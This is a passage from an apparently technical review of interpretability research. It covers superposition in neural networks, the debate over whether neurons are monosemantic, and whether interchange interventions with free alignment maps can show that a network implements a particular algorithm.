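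Such explanations are hard to extend. McCoy and colleagues needed more than 3,000 hours of computing on high-end GPUs to analyse six tasks in one model, and they had to choose the roles for each task by hand. Results may not carry over between models, even for a task as simple as addition. Gemma-2-9B, for example, receives each digit as a separate token, so it would have to combine the digits of 36 before it could place the number on a helix.

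## The claim that a network simulates a larger network

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which is why Lindsey and colleagues used learned features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) suggested that neurons do this because trained networks are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". The imaginary larger network has a separate neuron for every feature, such as the colour red or the name of a particular person, and most of its neurons are inactive at any moment. The real network does roughly what the larger one would do, with some errors because its features share neurons.

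This kind of simulation is very different from a virtual machine. Nobody loads a program, no part of the network is set aside for the simulated network, and the simulated network is larger than the one running it. A network can simulate a larger one only because most of the larger network is inactive most of the time.

### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition means storing more features than there are activations to store them in. Suppose a network has two activations and three features, A, B and C, each of which is either 0 or 1. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

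A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

The network stores the active features by adding their directions together, and reads a feature by taking the dot product of that sum with the feature's direction. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself. Its dot product with either of the others is −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees, and this unwanted value is called interference.

| Active features | Stored point | Readings for A, B, C | After relu |
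|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, relu removes all the interference. When two are active, both readings are half what they should be, and when all three are active, they cancel out.

Superposition reduces error when features are rare. If each feature is independently active on 1% of inputs, two or more are active on only about 0.03%, and the triangle's total squared error averages about 0.00015. A network that stored A and B perfectly and ignored C would have an error of about 0.0099, 65 times as much. But if each feature is active on half of all inputs, the triangle's error is 0.56, while ignoring C gives an error of only 0.25.

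Elhage and colleagues found that training leads to the same choice. They trained small networks to compress 20 features of decreasing importance into five activations and then recover them. When the features were always active, the networks stored the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the networks stored more of them. Networks without the final ReLU never stored more than five. In larger versions with equally important features, the directions representing the features formed opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons, though Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat shapes were partly a peculiarity of their toy models.

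### Storing features and computing with them

These networks only had to reproduce their inputs. To simulate a larger network, a small one must also compute what the larger one's neurons would compute. Elhage and colleagues gave one small example of this, a network trained to output the absolute value of each feature. Since |f| = relu(f) + relu(−f), separate circuits would need two neurons for every feature. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the trained network shared neurons among features instead.

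Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, worked out how far such sharing could go. Their main task is to compute, for every pair among m features that are each 0 or 1, whether both are active. The obvious network uses one neuron, relu(a + b − 1), for each pair, so it needs 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features. In their construction, each neuron receives a random group of features and computes relu(s − 1), where s is the number of active features in the group. To determine whether a and b are both active, the network averages the outputs of all the neurons that receive both.

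Suppose ten neurons each take features a and b as inputs, and one of them also takes c. If only a and b are active, all ten neurons output 1, so the average is 1. If only a and c are active, the neuron with all three inputs outputs 1, and the average is 0.1 instead of 0. Each neuron serves many pairs, and such errors stay small as long as few features are active together.

If the inputs are already in superposition, the number of neurons required grows as m^(2/3) according to the paper's abstract and as √m according to its theorem, ignoring logarithmic factors. Those factors are large. Even for inputs that arrive separately, the proof sketch uses a width proportional to (log m)⁸, which is about five million for 1,000 features, or ten times what the obvious network needs, so the construction saves neurons only when there are far more features.

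Hänni and colleagues also designed layers that correct accumulated errors. These layers let a deep network with d neurons per layer emulate logic circuits about d^1.5 gates wide, so 10,000 neurons per layer could emulate a circuit roughly a million gates wide, again ignoring logarithmic factors. This is the closest result to a proof that a network can simulate a larger one, but it covers only on-off logic in which few gates are active, and the weights are chosen by hand.

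Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights already contains the answer for every pair in a form that a weighted sum can read. They take this as a sign that real networks may well use their construction. But it is also a reason for caution with probes, because a probe can find such an answer in an untrained layer.

Micah Adler and Nir Shavit proved limits on computation in superposition in the same year, by counting how much the parameters can specify. A layer with d inputs and d outputs has d² weights, so it can't encode many more than d² separate calculations. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), Adler and Shavit's own construction comes close to that limit by applying a threshold after every stage. A layer can store exponentially more features than it can compute, as *Compressed Computation* (2025) notes in summarising their results. Finding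 that a network stores a huge number of features is therefore weak evidence that it computes nearly as many.

### An example that failed and one that worked

In 2025 Dan Braun and colleagues introduced a trained network that seemed to compute in superposition. It had 50 neurons and had to apply relu to each of 100 inputs, only a few of which were active at a time. The trained network had a lower error than the obvious strategy of handling 50 inputs perfectly and ignoring the others, which gives an average squared error of 0.083 per active input.

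Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to an unintended effect of the design. The inputs entered along random directions that overlapped slightly, and a path around the neurons carried the overlaps to the output. In effect, the neurons had to produce relu(x) + Mx, where the matrix M mixes the inputs together, and they could reduce the error by fitting the mixture without computing any extra relus. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage disappeared. When they took a network trained with the mixing and trained it further without it, its error quickly rose to that of the obvious strategy. They showed that the improvement depended on the mixture, but could not fully explain how the network fitted it.

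One of them soon helped to produce a better example in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026), which removed the mixing and trained the network to reduce the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. Made-up numbers show why the power matters. Suppose one network ignores half its inputs and has errors of 1 on half its outputs and 0 on the rest, while another spreads its errors and has 0.8 on every output. The first has the lower average square (0.5 against 0.64), but the second has the lower average fourth power (0.41 against 0.5).

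The new network handled all 100 inputs about equally well. Each input activates a "codeword" of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations produced by one input and placed them on the codeword neurons of another, the strongest output was the second input's. This held for every pair of inputs with codewords of the same length. Given the codewords, a description of the network with three adjustable numbers had 1.13 times the trained network's loss, while the best network in which inputs don't share neurons had about 26 times the trained network's loss.

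Training can therefore produce computation in superposition, at least in a network with one hidden layer and an unusual loss. When trained with ordinary squared error, the same network ignored half its inputs. Language models are trained with neither loss, so the experiment doesn't show whether they compute in superposition.

In one other case the larger network actually exists. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer language model on simple stories. Its feed-forward layers are very wide, and only their most strongly activated neurons stay on. The researchers then trained a smaller, ordinary dense layer to imitate a wide one, and superposition appeared as the features were squeezed together. This smaller layer literally simulates a larger network, whereas a normal language model has no larger network to copy.

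### "Already clean"

If neurons hold arbitrary mixtures of features, studying them one at a time makes little sense. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which express a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a long learned list, and to transcoders, which use such features to approximate a feed-forward layer.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its evidence, including some of his own. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an image classifier, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature among the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that as far as he knows nobody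 has published a second circuit with that structure.

He thinks that most neurons that appear to do several unrelated jobs started with one job and gradually extended it, a process he calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last of these would call the neuron polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated things.

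Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture but the same size and data. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the retrained version. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had neurons for broader categories, such as all cars, but did not start combining unrelated things, such as cars and dogs, in one neuron. This counts somewhat against the superposition hypothesis, which predicts that more unrelated features will share neurons when neurons are scarce.

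For language models, his main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. He counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90% of these "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He warns that the percentages depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and on what counts as one job.

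Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* in November 2026. They tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They then traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output, and found that most neurons have either a single role or one that far outweighs the others.

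Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using only the description, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active on a passage. This test was fairly easy because the other passages were random text, and even the one-word description "Colorado" would rule out nearly all of them. A harder test was to predict the neuron's activation token by token. Where the neuron was strongly active, the predictions could repair 73% of the repairable damage from removing it. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

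Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute. Each neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total at each position. Shone and Dunlap translated these contributions into words with the J-lens, a tool that Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe as reading out the concepts a model represents in its intermediate layers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" in both cases.

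In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This finding bears more directly on the simulation claim than any other in the dispute. In Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network, a neuron contributes to 10 to 12 unrelated outputs whenever it is active, so a language model that worked the same way should produce mixed contributions constantly. The true figure could be higher than 1%, since a readout in words may miss contributions that are weak or have no name, but it would have to be far higher for the language model to resemble that network.

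### The case for learned features

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) set out the opposing view two months before Cammarata's essay, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They hold that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context, so researchers need to replace neurons with learned features. Even with a perfect list of features, some of the apparent connections between them would be useless or harmful by-products, because features in different layers interact through the residual stream, which has too few dimensions to keep them separate.

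Cammarata also says that sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons, according to a summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026). *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) partly supports this for transcoders, a related method. Across 13 transcoders for models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, nearly half of the active features in late layers were copies of single neurons. The other features varied with the random seed used in training, which suggests that they depend partly on the method. But they also included many interpretable concepts that no single neuron represents, and researchers who dropped transcoders altogether would lose some of these.

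The most detailed reply to Goodfire concerns sparsity. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. inneratom-ai also objects that Tigges and colleagues omitted an expert that is always on from their count. With it included, their model keeps about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%.

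An explanation that involves 286,000 neurons for a single token will be hard to read, however clear each neuron is. This is a good reason not to expect to understand whole models soon, but it isn't evidence for superposition, because a model could need that many neurons even if each had exactly one role.

There is evidence that neurons are a poor choice for AlexNet, an older image classifier. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that the directions in which its activations vary most give fuller and clearer explanations than neurons do. Cammarata could accept this result, since he blames older architectures for much of the mess.

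Part of the disagreement is about when a unit counts as having one meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several criteria that researchers use, including a coherent set of inputs and a single causal role, and notes that a unit can meet one and fail another. The "John" neuron seems to have a single causal role but not a coherent set of inputs.

*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) falls between the two camps. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the feed-forward neurons, partly because having it in both places would create too much interference. The stream also needs more compression. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens but only 4,096 numbers per position, so the tokens' directions can't all be perpendicular. Her view fits the present evidence better than either camp's.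 If it is right, language models store far more features than they have dimensions, but they don't simulate a network with far more neurons than their own.

### Observations that would decide it

Much of the evidence that people have offered for superposition fits a network of neurons with one role each.

| Observation | Could neurons with one role each explain it? |
|---|---|
| A neuron is active on unrelated texts | Yes, if it contributes the same thing each time, as with "John" |
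| Only a small share of neurons matters for each token | Yes |
| A learned list has more features than the layer has neurons | Yes, if it splits a broad neuron for cars into many kinds of car |
| A probe can read many combinations of features | Yes, since even random weights allow this |
| A layer computes more independent functions than it has neurons, and later layers use them | No |
| Unrelated features disturb each other in proportion to the neurons they share | No |

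Even a neuron with two genuinely unrelated roles need not be a sign of superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives several other causes. In one, the network has no more features than neurons, but the features don't line up with individual neurons. A rotated alignment map corrects this.

Counting neurons and features is not enough to establish the fifth observation. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) points out that several mechanisms are consistent with having far fewer neurons than features. Low average error is not enough either, since a layer with enough outputs can make a mistake on most inputs even when its expected share of wrong outputs is below 10⁻²¹. Researchers would have to name the functions, check them on whole inputs, and intervene on the shared neurons, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did with their codewords.

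The last observation would be the strongest evidence, because it tests a prediction about errors. In the triangle, A and B each fall to half strength whenever they occur together, regardless of what they represent. A language model that simulated a larger network should make similar errors on rare combinations of unrelated features, and researchers should be able to calculate from the overlaps which combinations will cause them. If each neuron had only one role, there would be no reason to expect such errors.

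## Whether any network can be said to implement any algorithm

Researchers use interventions to distinguish networks that follow an algorithm from networks that merely give the same answers. But if the tests are loose enough, every network will count as running every algorithm, and saying that a network runs a particular one will be uninformative. Philosophers raised the same worry earlier about rocks and walls.

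### A rock that computes parity

In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite machine. John Searle made a similar argument in 1992, using the wall behind him as an example. Geiger and colleagues, in their paper on computational explanation, attribute an earlier version to Ian Hinckfuss.

Suppose a rock in the sun warms by a tenth of a degree each minute while someone reads the digits 1, 0, 1, 1 aloud beside it. A two-state parity machine, which changes state at every 1, would start in the even state and go through odd, odd, even and odd as it read the same digits.

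| Digit | Rock's temperature | Parity machine |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 20.0° | even |
| 1 | 20.1° | odd |
| 0 | 20.2° | odd |
| 1 | 20.3° | even |
| 1 | 20.4° | odd |

Let "even" mean 20.0° or 20.3°, and let "odd" mean 20.1°, 20.2° or 20.4°. Under these labels, the rock passes through the machine's states in the right order. This works because the rock never returns to an earlier temperature, so we can give each moment any label we like, and different labels would make the same rock implement a different machine.

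In 1996 Chalmers answered Putnam by requiring that the rules also hold in cases that didn't occur. If the second digit had been 1, the parity machine would have gone back to "even", but the rock would still have reached 20.2°, a temperature labelled "odd".

This requirement excludes the rock, but not a voice recorder. If we label every possible recording of digits "even" or "odd" according to the number of 1s in it, the recorder will reach the correct state for any sequence of digits, even though we, not the recorder, worked out the parity when we wrote the labels. With other labels, the same recorder would count as implementing any other machine that reads digits.

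Chalmers also requires the physical system to have a separate part for each component of the machine's state, and these parts must affect one another as the machine's rules specify. A machine that adds in columns, for example, needs separate parts for the carry and the current digit. Interchange interventions on neural networks test for much the same thing, so one might expect Putnam's argument not to apply to them.

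### What a free map can do

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that they are not safe if the alignment map can be any reversible function. Distributed alignment search only rotates a layer's activations before swapping coordinates. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if researchers may rearrange the activations in any way that they can undo. Every algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with every network that does the task, under five assumptions:

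- One could number the possible inputs, as one could with texts or digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer. For transformers with random weights and unlimited numerical precision, this is true with probability 1.
- From every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons for the algorithm's variables, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
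- The network does the task correctly.

The theorem depends mostly on the second assumption, which requires each layer to retain enough information to recover the input. The hand-built sameness network doesn't satisfy this assumption, because its first layer has the same activations whether a and b are both 0 or both 1, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

A network for the sameness task might instead have different activations for each of the 16 inputs, which we can number from 1 to 16. A map can turn the activations for input 5 into the pair (5, 5), those for input 9 into (9, 9), and so on. We can then let the first coordinate stand for the variable "a and b are the same". It carries that information because the input's number determines whether a and b match.

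Copying the first coordinate from input 9 into input 5 gives (9, 5), a pair that no input produces. The map must convert this pair back into activations before the network can continue, and these can be any activations that never occur in the network's normal operation. If the algorithm predicts "yes" for this swap, the map can assign the pair activations that make the network output "yes". The same can be done for all 240 such mixed pairs, so every swap succeeds, whatever the network does between its input and its output.

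### Untrained networks that pass the test

The theorem shows that such maps exist but not that anyone could find them. So Sutter and colleagues trained different kinds of maps, from simple rotations to multilayer reversible neural networks, and tested them on examples not used in training.

In the language task, a sentence introduces two people, Juana and Kristi, and later breaks off just before naming the person Kristi gave something to. The model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first, and outputs the name of the person who is not the giver.

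They tried this on four Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the two larger models learned the task. But with reversible neural networks as maps, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100% in untrained models of all four sizes, whose weights were random. The theorem doesn't apply to these untrained models, because they can't do the task. The map had evidently learned to do the task itself, using the information about the sentence that random layers preserve.

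The complexity of the map still matters, because training apparently puts the variable into a form that a simple map can recover. The largest model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start of training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, roughly in step with the model's own accuracy.

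Results on the sameness task were similar. Linear maps found the judgements about the two pairs in the early layers of a small trained network but did much worse in the third. The more powerful maps did almost perfectly in every layer, so the apparent difference between layers disappeared. They also scored over 80% in networks with random weights.

Accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map for one algorithm, which stores the first object and does everything else at the end. A map could fit 1,000 training swaps almost perfectly, but not 1.28 million. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the map was too small, because no two of the 1.28 million inputs they checked had the same activations. The difficulty of training a map therefore gives some protection against false alignments, but how much depends on the size of the map, not on whether the network follows the algorithm.

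### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Trouble can also come from sources other than a free map. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to list the possible explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

Several algorithms compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of a and b is true. One computes "a or b" and "a and b", and answers 1 if the first is true and the second false. Another checks "a but not b" and "b but not a", and answers 1 if either is true. Single neurons can be ambiguous too. A neuron that computes a + b has the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible inputs. It is an "or" gate if the threshold for "true" is between 0 and 1, and an "and" gate if the threshold is between 1 and 2.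 The rest of the network rules out some of these readings, but often not all.

Méloux and colleagues searched in both of the ways that researchers usually work:

| Starting point | What they found in one network |
|---|---|
| Find a circuit that does the task alone, then interpret its neurons | 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each |
| Choose an algorithm, then look for its variables in the network | 159 mappings with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, for just two algorithms |

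As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, though the decline stopped at about four functions.

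These totals exaggerate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. A network with a duplicate neuron will have many such pairs, but they don't conflict, since the network is only storing a result twice. The real conflict is that both of the algorithms they tested had perfect mappings. Their mappings used groups of neurons, without rotations or reversible networks, so restricting the map wouldn't remove the conflict.

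Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't determine which explanation is correct either. Méloux and colleagues point out that a single extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation, and in their experiments more than one explanation remained after applying a simplicity criterion.

### Different circuits for the same computation

Nobody can list all the explanations of a language model, but researchers can extract circuits from one repeatedly and compare them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this with five Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion weights, using a copying task. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again, and the model should supply the target. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed condition.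 They extracted three circuits for each condition in each model, 75 in all.

In the largest model, two circuits extracted from the same band shared an average of 38.5% of their combined connections, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were consistently bigger. These differences don't necessarily mean that the models use a separate mechanism to copy rare words.

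Bayat Makou and colleagues found no reliable evidence of this. When they added the connections found for only one band to the core shared by all the circuits, performance on the other bands improved by 81% to 97% as much as on that band. In the four larger models, the connections common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. Interchange interventions also showed that activations from one band could stand in for those from another.

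A comparison like this could also miss real differences, so they built a case that had one by training small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. In the six models that demonstrably used different components for the two rules, they found with the same procedure that the circuits differed in what they did as well as how they looked.

Having many valid circuits is therefore less of a concern, because they may all carry out the same computation. The study compares circuits with each other, not with proposed algorithms, so it doesn't establish how many algorithms would fit that computation. It also doesn't examine individual positions in the text or features inside a component.

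Sun and Toneva go further and estimate whether two networks share an interpretation without stating what it is. Their method makes variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect the behaviour in question. If two networks work in the same way, a variant of the first should be about as similar to the second as it is to the first. The score is 1 when the networks can't be told apart by similarity and 0 when every variant is closer to its own original.

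They tested the score on transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 once. They designed six procedures for this task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same procedure scored high. Pairs with different sorting procedures scored 0.43 on average, and pairs that combined a sorting network with a counting network scored 0.01. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, GPT-2 models scored 0.73 when compared with one another and Pythia models scored 0.92, but comparisons between the two families scored 0.13. Earlier studies had also found that the two families use different circuits for this task.

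This is good evidence that networks that follow different procedures can differ measurably, even when their answers agree. But the method measures similarity by how well a linear function converts one network's activations into the other's. If any reversible function were allowed, all networks that preserve their inputs would look alike. The method therefore relies on the same restriction that Sutter and colleagues question.

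### One circuit redescribed as another

Geiger and colleagues describe a small circuit that is useful for testing possible restrictions. It does the sameness task with two inner parts. The first is 1 if a and b are the same, but nothing uses the result. The second computes the whole answer from all four inputs at once, with 1 for "yes", and the output copies it. Most people would deny that this circuit computes whether each pair is the same and then compares the two results.

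Its states still translate into those of a circuit that does. In this translation, the first part is the judgement about a and b. The judgement about c and d is "same" when the two parts have equal values and "different" when they don't. With the inputs 1, 0, 0, 1, a differs from b and c differs from d, so the answer is "yes".

| Run | First part | Second part | Translated judgements | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
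| Normal | 0 | 1 | different, different | yes |
| Change only the first part | 1 | 1 | same, same | yes |
| Change only the first judgement, using the translation | 1 | 0 | same, different | no |

In the last row, the circuit outputs "no", as the algorithm predicts, but only because the translation also changed the second part, which put the new answer directly where the output copies it from. The translation can also account for the middle row, where changing an idle part has no effect, by counting that change as a change in both judgements at once.

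### Restricting the map

The most common remedy is to allow only linear maps. It works on the redescribed circuit, because no weighted sum of two bits can show whether they are equal, so a linear map can't recover the judgement about c and d.

Sutter and colleagues also provide a fairer test, in which they knew the right answer because they had trained some networks to follow one algorithm and others to follow another. The task involves three pairs of objects, and the correct output is "yes" if the middle pair matches and at least one outer pair matches. The first algorithm checks whether the first and middle pairs both match, then whether the middle and last pairs both match, and outputs "yes" if either check succeeds. The second checks whether the middle pair matches and whether at least one outer pair matches, and outputs "yes" if both checks succeed.

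With linear maps, the right algorithm fitted perfectly in the layer where training had placed the variables, while the wrong one reached about 75% in the first kind of network and 65% in the second. With the reversible neural networks in place of linear maps, both algorithms fitted both kinds of network almost perfectly. The test was easy for linear maps, though, because training had put each variable in its own group of neurons.

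The restriction relies on the assumption that networks store their variables linearly. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence don't always store them this way. In one case that Geiger and colleagues describe, the direction of a vector identified the symbol and its size gave the symbol's place in the sequence. Someone who searched such a network only for linearly stored variables would wrongly conclude that it has no variable for the symbol at a given place.

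Sutter and colleagues cite language models' representations of weekdays on a circle and numbers on a helix as evidence of non-linear storage. Geiger and colleagues count such shapes as linear features with several dimensions, and say that nobody has yet found a non-linear variable in a large pretrained language model. The disagreement is partly about what "linear" means, since a rotation can find the plane that contains a circle, but no single weighted sum gives the position on it.

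When a variable appears to be encoded non-linearly, researchers may also have chosen the wrong variable, as happened with black and white discs in Othello-GPT. This is a practical reason to try linear maps first. Most of the strongest intervention results on trained networks used directions, rotations or single neurons, so the theorem about free maps doesn't apply to them.

Even linear maps can match an algorithm to a network too easily, as distributed alignment search did in large layers with random weights. Sutter and colleagues also found linear maps that were more accurate than the network itself, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task. They lean towards linear maps because the results follow the model's progress in training more closely, but they say they can't formalise this intuition.

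A more flexible rule would weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers who used probes faced the same trade-off and never agreed on how much accuracy justifies added complexity. A more modest version of the rule avoids that question by having researchers report the simplest map that works on the trained network and the simplest that works on an untrained copy. If the two maps are equally complex, the alignment is not evidence of a learned algorithm.

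### Requiring the map to work on new inputs

Another possible rule is that the map must work on inputs unlike those used to find it. A map that stores a separate choice for every swap, like the one in the theorem, would fail on new inputs.

This rule removed the most striking of the false alignments. In the sentence task, Sutter and colleagues had tested their maps on new sentences, but with names already used in training the maps. When they tested with different names, they could no longer find a working alignment for the 410-million-weight model with random weights. For the trained model, reversible networks still gave a perfect alignment and linear maps a reasonably good one.

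Testing the map on new inputs didn't help with the three pairs of objects. Each object is a list of random numbers, so the map had never seen the test objects, and the wrong algorithm still fitted almost perfectly. A network that does a task well keeps the information needed for every sensible way of doing it, and a powerful map can learn a general rule for converting one way into another. The redescribed circuit is an extreme example because its translation is exact for all 16 inputs, so no new input of the same kind could expose it.

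Testing on new inputs is therefore a good way to catch maps that have memorised their examples or learned to do the task themselves, but it is much less effective at showing which of two correct algorithms a network implements.

### Implementation and explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the result. They hold that a network implements an algorithm if some permitted translation makes the two match, and for a minimal notion of implementation they are willing to permit any translation. Even such a match is informative, because it gives a recipe for controlling the network in terms of the algorithm's variables. The redescribed circuit does output "no" when someone makes the change the translation specifies. They compare the theorem with results like Conant and Ashby's on regulators, which also guarantee an internal structure without limiting the mapping that reveals it.

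They then say that a network can implement an algorithm that doesn't explain its behaviour. They think a good explanation should help to predict what the network will do on inputs that nobody has tried, or after further training. Researchers usually want an explanation so that they can make such predictions, since they see only a small sample of behaviour and tasks rarely have exact boundaries.

Their example is a child who sees two shapes and two faces and can say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both differ. If the child judges separately whether the faces match, and arrows then replace the faces, the child only has to connect the arrows to that judgement, and the rest will work as before. The redescribed circuit computes the whole answer from all four inputs, without a separate judgement about the second pair, so it might have to learn the new task from the beginning.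 Anyone who took the translation as an explanation would expect the circuit to adapt easily, and would probably be wrong.

There is some evidence that this works for real models. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and others that used only linear maps to locate a model's variables. The study found that these variables helped predict the model's answers on altered versions of a task. One task was to decide whether a price lies between two numbers, and an altered version might give the price in Turkish lira. Roughly, models answered correctly when they had matched the new input to the algorithm they already used.

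Judging explanations by prediction also allows for imperfect networks. Suppose a network does the sameness task but wrongly treats one pair of different objects as the same. An algorithm with that exception written into it fits the network exactly, but the algorithm without it may still be the better explanation, because it is simpler and lets us describe the exception as a mistake.

A drawback of this approach is that the best explanation depends partly on what someone wants to predict. Méloux and colleagues make a similar point with classical mechanics, where physicists use two formulations that posit different basic quantities but make identical predictions. Likewise, if two algorithms predicted the same behaviour in every circumstance anyone cared about, choosing between them would make no practical difference.

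For learned optimisers, however, the choice of description matters, because whether a network is a mesa-optimiser depends on the algorithm it implements. If any translation is allowed, a large enough network that always picks the best move implements both a search for that move and a table of best moves. The definition then no longer distinguishes chess programs from bottle caps by their internal workings. It becomes useful again if researchers ask which description predicts something new. By that standard, the Sokoban network's gains from extra computing time are better evidence of search than a perfect alignment score would be.
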